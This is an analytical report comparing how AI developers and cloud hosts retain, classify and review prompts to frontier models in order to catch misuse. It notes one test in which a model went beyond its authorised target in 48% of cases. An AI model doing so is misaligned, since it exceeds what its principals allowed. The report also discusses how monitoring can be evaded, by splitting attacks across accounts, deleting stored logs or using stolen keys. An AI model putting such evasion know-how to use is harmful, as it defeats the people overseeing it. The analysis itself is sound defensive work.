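| Project | Account | Effective mode | Can the project use Fable 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `inherit` | `none` | `none` | No |
| `inherit` | `aws_review` | `aws_review` | Yes |
| `aws_review` | `none` | `aws_review` | Yes |
| `none` | `aws_review` | `none` | No |
| `inherit` | `inherit` | Model default | No, the customer must opt in first |

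As the third row shows, setting the account to `none` does not prevent an employee with the right permission from turning on `aws_review` for one project. To prevent that, the company needs an organisation-wide access rule. AWS provides examples, including one that blocks all retention and another that allows Amazon to store text but blocks any mode that permits human review.

The settings also apply to one Region at a time, so a company that blocks retention in Virginia has not blocked it in Frankfurt. Projects exist on only one of Bedrock's two interfaces, and on the other a customer can choose a mode only for the whole account in a given Region.

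Even with `aws_review` on, Amazon stores no prompts to models that need no retention, such as Claude Opus 4.8.

The old `provider_data_share` setting still works, but AWS says it does not currently share text with any developer and treats the setting like `aws_review`. Customers who used the old setting in June do not have to change anything, but they would be wise to switch, because it still gives AWS permission to share their text if sharing resumes.

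AWS can also approve an account for zero retention on a particular model. It then adds `none` to the modes allowed for that model. With this approval, the customer in the first row could use Fable 5 with nothing stored.

The three systems divide the work as follows.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | `aws_review` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Customer's storage, in the ZDR version | Customer's cloud account | Amazon's storage |
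| Who controls the keys | Customer | Customer | Amazon, with customer keys planned under EFS |
| What the software reads | Related requests | A rolling window of traffic | All Fable traffic from up to 30 days |
| Who gets the alert | Customer, plus a limited signal to OpenAI | Customer | Amazon, which may then email the customer |
| Who can investigate the text | Customer, or OpenAI if the customer shares it | Customer | Amazon, or the customer if it kept logs |
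| Who can suspend the account | OpenAI | Anthropic on its own service, Amazon on Bedrock | Amazon |

Anthropic has not explained whether an EFS alert can lead to a suspension if the customer does nothing about it. On Bedrock, Anthropic would presumably have to ask Amazon to act.

### Careless customers and stolen keys

A customer's own security team can tell a planned security test from an employee attacking a competitor. The customer is also well placed to stop an AI agent that is deleting files it should leave alone.

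But a careless customer may not read the alerts. Suppose a bank sends one million requests a day and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000. The bank would get 100 false alarms a day. Checking them at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours, which is full-time work for about three people. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a false-alarm rate when announcing its system. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had said little about handling false alarms.

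Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI learns the category and severity of each alert, so it could act if a customer ignored several serious ones. Under `aws_review`, Amazon's staff can investigate without waiting for the customer. But they know less about the business than the customer does, and they email any questions to the address on the account, which a careless customer may not check either.

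Sending alerts to customers works best when credentials have been stolen, because the customer wants to catch the intruder and can check with the employee whose key was used. Both new systems should work better in these cases than monitoring by a host that knows only that an account's traffic looks odd.

Prompt logging and alerts could still fail if the intruder has access to more than the model. Someone who gained wide access to a victim's cloud account, as the intruder in Sysdig's Bedrock case did, might be able to delete stored prompts or read the alerts. A customer can make this harder by keeping the logs in a separate account that ordinary employees and their keys cannot access.

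### Malicious customers and attacks spread across accounts

When the customer is the one misusing the model, EFS as announced could send the alert only to that customer. The customer would also control the stored text, which is the same weakness as in the customer-held logs of Anthropic's 2023 framework.

Private Safety Processing handles this better, because OpenAI gets a signal even if the customer ignores its own alert. But if the customer insists that it was running an authorised security test, OpenAI cannot read the text to check. It then has to accept the explanation, demand evidence, or suspend the customer based on a category and a severity score. It could impose Safety Retention and read requests flagged after that, but it has to warn the customer in writing first.

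Of the three, `aws_review` is the most useful against a malicious customer. Amazon stores the text where the customer cannot delete it, and its staff can read flagged requests without asking the customer. The weakness is that Anthropic cannot help read those requests, though it probably knows more than Amazon about new jailbreaks for Claude.

Both developers reduce the danger by limiting who can use their systems. A large bank is much less likely to be a front for criminals than a newly registered customer. But vetting the bank does not rule out a dishonest employee, especially one who helps run its security team and receives the alerts.

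Developers could also make customer-held logs harder to tamper with. A service could refuse to answer a prompt until it had saved a copy, and could keep a short digital fingerprint of each saved record so that changing or deleting the record would leave a mismatch. OpenAI says customers must meet "additional technical and operational requirements" to use zero data retention (ZDR) with Private Safety Processing, which may include measures like these.

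Attacks spread across several customers are the hardest for all three systems to detect. OpenAI and Anthropic both want to detect coordination across accounts, but neither said in its announcement whether its software would compare accounts belonging to different customers. Each customer's text would be stored separately under separate keys. OpenAI gets a signal only when the software identifies a risk, so it might get nothing if ten requests in each of five accounts all looked harmless.

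The developer's software could combine low-level scores from many customers before anyone raises an alarm. Each customer would have to let something derived from its prompts leave its storage, even if the text stayed there. Banks might accept sharing a numerical score more readily than a summary of what their employees had asked.

Amazon has an advantage here because it stores Fable traffic from many Bedrock customers and could compare their accounts, though it has not said whether it makes such comparisons. It would still miss any part of the attack that went through another company's platform, as some of the Claude resellers' traffic did.

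### Few published tests

OpenAI said in August that it was testing its system with early customers but gave no results, and Anthropic reported no test results for EFS in September. We therefore cannot tell from these announcements what share of attacks either system catches, how often it raises false alarms, or how long it takes.

Anthropic's announcement includes praise from Wells Fargo, Stripe and other companies. Because these companies helped design EFS, their praise is reasonable evidence that it meets large customers' demands for control over their data, but not that it detects attacks. Help Net Security also observes that the companies were self-selected.

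Gogia thought OpenAI's design was feasible but hard to verify. Customers can see how often the developer uses their keys, and on Bedrock they can query which retention mode is in force and confirm that a blocked model returns an error. They cannot easily check whether any of the developer's employees have seen their text.

With the developer's permission, a bank could measure detection by hiding 100 staged attacks among its ordinary traffic and counting the alerts. If it got alerts for 60, the detection rate for attacks of that kind would probably be between 50% and 70%. If several banks split a staged attack among them, they would also learn whether the software could connect the parts.

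### Temporary zero retention

OpenAI listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing as available by late November. EFS was further behind. Anthropic's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, described it as rolling out in phases to eligible customers but did not guarantee access. On November 4, AWS still said the programme "plans to enable" customer-controlled keys and storage.

Until EFS is ready, Anthropic lets eligible companies use the Fable models with zero retention in their internal business applications. Some products built on Claude can offer this option to their eligible business customers. Anthropic can withdraw the option, for example in response to misuse.

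The concession is awkward for Anthropic, which weeks earlier had called retention "essential" against sophisticated attacks. Anthropic may reasonably consider these companies low-risk, but an intruder who steals a key from one of them can use Fable without leaving any stored text to search. Real-time classifiers still check each request.

AWS says that the arrangement ends on December 31, 2026, after which Amazon will store all of these customers' Fable traffic for up to 30 days. As of late November, Anthropic calls the arrangement temporary on its Covered Models page but gives no end date. The December date may apply only to Bedrock.

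The two companies' normal retention rules conflict too. Anthropic requires storage for "at least 30 days" on every platform, including Bedrock, while AWS promises customers that it will keep the text for "up to 30 days". AWS can meet both terms only by deleting each prompt after exactly 30 days.

The likely explanation is that their contract specifies 30 days, which Anthropic published as a minimum to preserve evidence and Amazon published as a maximum to reassure customers. AWS's rules are the better guide for Bedrock, because Amazon stores the text there. The difference would matter in a long investigation, because Anthropic says it can keep text longer if a safety investigation needs it, but AWS lists no such exception for Fable.

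If EFS is not ready on Bedrock when the temporary arrangement ends, a bank that has been using Fable with zero retention will have to let Amazon store its prompts, negotiate an extension or go back to an older Claude model.

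## How the channels compare in December 2026

By December 2026, businesses could get Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic or through Amazon, Microsoft or Google. OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft sold GPT-6 Astra, and Google offered it to selected customers. Amazon's and Google's clouds brought in 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to CNA's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud*.

### OpenAI arrives on Bedrock

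Microsoft's exclusive deal to distribute OpenAI's models expired in April 2026. On April 28, AWS began offering them on Bedrock in a limited preview, according to Amazon (2026). GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 followed in June, and the three GPT-5.6 models became generally available on July 9. AWS made Astra generally available on September 8 (*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026), five days after OpenAI began its own rollout.

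AWS stores much less text from Astra than from Fable. Under its November 4 rules, AWS keeps only the traffic that classifiers flag, for up to 30 days, and analyses it with automated offline monitoring. The rules cover every OpenAI model on Bedrock except four whose weights anyone can download. Eligible customers can ask AWS to store nothing.

AWS employees do not normally read the stored text either. Except for images that may show child sexual abuse, AWS reviews prompts only for models whose developer requires it. In late November, those were the three Fable models. OpenAI apparently asked Amazon for less monitoring than Anthropic did. It also seems to have accepted less than it does by default on its own API, where it keeps logs of all use for up to 30 days, which may include prompts and answers.

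OpenAI may have had a commercial reason. Amazon advertised that customers could use Astra without agreeing to share data with OpenAI, a useful selling point after the complaints about Fable 5 in June.

Keeping only flagged traffic protects honest customers' privacy. If a bank sends a million requests and the classifiers flag one in 1,000, AWS stores 1,000 of them. But if an attacker splits an attack across many requests, the offline software can compare only the flagged ones, whereas on Fable it could compare them all. AWS does not explain whether "classifier-flagged traffic" includes the rest of a flagged conversation. If it does, split attacks would be somewhat easier to detect.

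### Two models on four channels

The tables below cover ordinary customers without a zero-retention exemption. "Documented" means the company running the service describes the safeguard in its rules or technical guides. "Claimed" means the evidence is an announcement, a press report or another company's statement. "Unknown" means none of these sources settles the point. All dates are in 2026.

**Claude Fable 5.2**

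| | Anthropic's API | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | Google's Agent Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Yes (documented, Nov) | Yes, according to Anthropic (claimed, Nov) | Yes (documented, Nov) | Yes, according to Anthropic (claimed, Nov) |
| Retention | All text, at least 30 days (documented, Nov) | All text, up to 30 days (documented, Nov) | All text, at least 30 days (documented, Nov) | All text, up to 30 days (documented, Nov) |
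| Human review | Anthropic, for example when text is flagged (documented, Jul) | AWS (documented, Nov) | Anthropic, for example when text is flagged (documented, Jul) | Google, if flagged (documented, Nov) |
| Identity checks | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Questions about the company and its plans, for some Fable 5 customers (documented, undated) |
| Who can act against an account | Anthropic (documented, Nov) | AWS (documented, Nov) | Anthropic (documented, Nov) | Google (documented, Nov) |
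| Less restricted version | Mythos 5.2, for approved partners (documented, Nov) | Unknown for Mythos 5.2 | Unknown for Mythos 5.2 | Monitoring rules cover Mythos (documented, Nov), but availability of 5.2 is unknown |

**GPT-6 Astra**

| | OpenAI's API | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | Google's Agent Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Checks on single requests (claimed, Aug) | Classifiers flag traffic (documented, Nov), but whether they block it is unknown | Filters on prompts and answers (documented, May) | Classifiers search stored text (documented, Nov), but real-time blocking is unknown |
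| Retention | Logs of all use, up to 30 days (documented, Nov) | Flagged text only, up to 30 days (documented, Nov) | Text selected for human review (documented, May), for an unknown period | All text, up to 30 days (documented, Nov) |
| Human review | Flagged text under Safety Retention (documented, Nov), otherwise unknown | None for text (documented, Nov) | Microsoft, when needed (documented, May) | Google, if flagged (documented, Nov) |
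| Identity checks | Unknown | Unknown | Limited-access programme at launch (claimed, Sep) | Selected customers only (claimed, Oct) |
| Who can act against an account | OpenAI (documented, Nov) | AWS (documented, Nov) | Microsoft (documented, May) | Google (documented, Nov) |
| Less restricted version | Unknown | Unknown for Astra | Unknown | Unknown |

The Foundry entries for Astra are the least certain. Microsoft wrote those rules for OpenAI's models generally, and the May version predates Astra. Microsoft later announced that Foundry would first offer Astra through its Limited Access Program, but it is unclear what applicants had to prove.

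A Foundry customer who switches from Fable to Astra moves from Anthropic's monitoring to Microsoft's, although the Azure account stays the same.

Google, like Amazon, sells Claude in two versions: one that Google manages, with data processed inside Google Cloud's boundary, and one that Anthropic manages, which customers sign in to and pay for through Google. The table covers the Google-managed version. Anthropic leaves data handling for that version to Google, according to its *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*.

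It is unclear whether Anthropic sees any of that data. Google Cloud's current monitoring rules, *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, still require customers to enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5. But Anthropic wrote in July that retained text stays in Google's cloud.

Both could be true if Anthropic's software searches the text there. In August, Google Cloud wrote that Google used automated tools to investigate stored prompts. By late November, it had changed "Google" to "Google and Model Providers". The sharing rule could also be out of date, since it lists only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon kept its old data-sharing setting after the company no longer needed it.

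### Where a host is stricter

Google's written rules for Astra are stricter than Amazon's. Google classes Astra as "Advanced AI", along with the cheaper Sol, Terra and Luna models, and stores all prompts sent to these models and all their answers. Google staff can read flagged prompts, and Google can suspend the customer.

This should help Google find an attack split across many requests, though few customers can test it yet. OpenAI's models entered private preview on Google's cloud in October, according to Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026). As of November 23, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* listed no wider release. Mynavi News' *Google Cloud、OpenAIモデルを提供開始* (2026) reports that Google says it runs the models on dedicated infrastructure behind an isolated gateway and connects them to its audit logs. These measures help keep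 outsiders away from customers' data but do not stop a customer from misusing the model.

Some of Google's other protections are in the *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, a Google Cloud contract that customers must accept for each project. The addendum overrides customers' earlier privacy choices. Google ordinarily exempts large customers with a master agreement from prompt logging, but not under this addendum. Google stores the logged text outside the customer's account, so a malicious customer should not be able to delete it.

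Resellers must impose equivalent obligations on certain customers and let Google enforce those obligations directly. This could help when a reseller ignores its customers' misuse, but it would do little against the secret proxy services that resold Claude, because they never intended to follow contracts.

Google also asks some customers about their company and planned use before they can enable Fable 5, according to Google Cloud. An attacker can lie, but Google can still compare the answers with the account's later behaviour.

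Google reserves less power to read prompts sent to its own cyber model than prompts sent to Claude. When large customers use Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), the logs stay in their own environment and Google employees do not review them. Google may consider this safe because it approves those customers first. But if a company used both Gemini and Claude for security work, Google employees would read some of its Claude prompts and none of its Gemini prompts.

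Another useful control covers only Google's own models. Since November 11, companies that build apps on Gemini have been able to attach an anonymous ID for each user to their requests. If one user of a chatbot breaks the rules, Google can identify that user's traffic without suspending the whole project. A similar label for Claude and Astra would help when many users share one account.

If Microsoft finds signs of severe or repeated abuse by a customer exempt from human review, it may ask that customer to give up the exemption.

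A developer can also undo a host's stricter rules. Google exempts a project from the addendum if the developer approves zero data retention for it. A customer could therefore choose Google for its extensive monitoring while another customer using the same model there has no stored text to monitor.

### Cyber models for selected customers

Developers also sell models that do more security work than their public versions. On August 11, Amazon began offering two from OpenAI to eligible Bedrock customers. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for cybersecurity. Daybreak Blue gives access to GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Amazon said its security teams were already using both to find and fix vulnerabilities.

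Customers enrol by contacting OpenAI or their AWS account team. Amazon does not explain who decides whether they are eligible or what they have to show. OpenAI probably has at least a say, because members of its Daybreak Access programme had priority for Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AWS could be checking customers against OpenAI's criteria or passing their applications to OpenAI.

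The eligibility check is especially important because Amazon says nobody can access prompts or answers from either model. AWS's general rule for OpenAI's closed models should still let software search flagged traffic. But ordinary security work with these models will often look suspicious, and no employee can read a flagged prompt to see whether it was part of an approved test.

Even careful vetting would not stop someone who steals a key from an approved company.

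Google monitors customers more when they use Claude through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which is for security work and covers recent Opus and Sonnet models. In August, Google wrote that its cloud did not support the programme. By late November, customers could enrol and turn on a setting called `advanced_ai_enabled`, which brings their use of these models under the addendum. Google then stores all their prompts and answers for up to 30 days, which it does not do for ordinary use of the same models.

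Google's terms are better than Amazon's for catching misuse, because Google's staff can investigate the customers with the most dangerous permissions. Some security firms will prefer Amazon's terms because their prompts may describe flaws that a client has not yet fixed. A leak from the monitoring system could reveal those flaws to an attacker.

Google admits customers to its own cyber models through an allowlist called the Fairwind Program. Because Google both develops and hosts the models, it is clearly responsible for checking customers.

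### Same model, same policy, same protection

Two customers can use the same model with very different safeguards, as Fable and Mythos show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the 5.1 versions as two configurations of one model. A customer who knows only that a host runs Anthropic's newest model therefore doesn't know how well protected that model is.

The card's summary distinguishes the two configurations by their safeguards, not by who hosts them. Results for Fable 5.1 should apply on Bedrock if Amazon uses the same weights, classifier version and settings.

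Results from tests of the model alone are easier to apply across platforms. Snowflake, a data company that also sells access to Astra, describes a test that OpenAI ran without production safeguards. On a difficult task, Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That improvement should mostly carry over to any host, although the software that directs the model could change its behaviour. The test does not measure any platform's filters or monitoring.

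A shared written policy is better evidence of similar safeguards than a shared model is, but safeguards can still differ under the same policy. Anthropic says its rules for Fable "follow the model" everywhere, yet the stored text may be examined by reviewers at three companies, who have different tools, knowledge of Claude and information about the customer. Protection can also differ between customers of the same host, because Azure filters Astra's answers according to thresholds set for each deployment.

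Even identical rules can produce very different results. For misuse that depends on human review, a rough formula is:

share caught = share flagged × share of flagged cases that reviewers recognise

Two hosts can publish the same policy but catch very different shares of serious misuse. Suppose both store text for 30 days and let employees read flagged prompts. If the first flags 80% of serious misuse and its reviewers recognise 90% of the flagged cases, it catches 72%. If the second flags 50% and its reviewers recognise 40% of those cases, it catches 20%.

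Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's monitoring rules contain no figures for either share. Microsoft promoted Fable 5 on Foundry as having "strong safeguards", but a customer can't tell from that phrase how many attacks the safeguards stop.

Real-time blocking is the easiest part to compare, since a tester can send the same prompts to every channel, but the sample has to be large. Suppose the classifiers block 95% of harmful prompts on Anthropic's API and 90% on a host. The tester would need about 430 prompts on each channel to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, and could easily miss it with only a few dozen.

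The tester would also have to record which model answered, because Fable 5's classifiers sent risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8. If one platform redirected requests and another let Fable answer them, counting refusals alone would hide the difference.

A host might block prompts at the same rate as Anthropic but miss attackers Anthropic would catch, because no one reads the host's alerts. Checking whether the channels catch the same attackers would require staged attacks on each platform.
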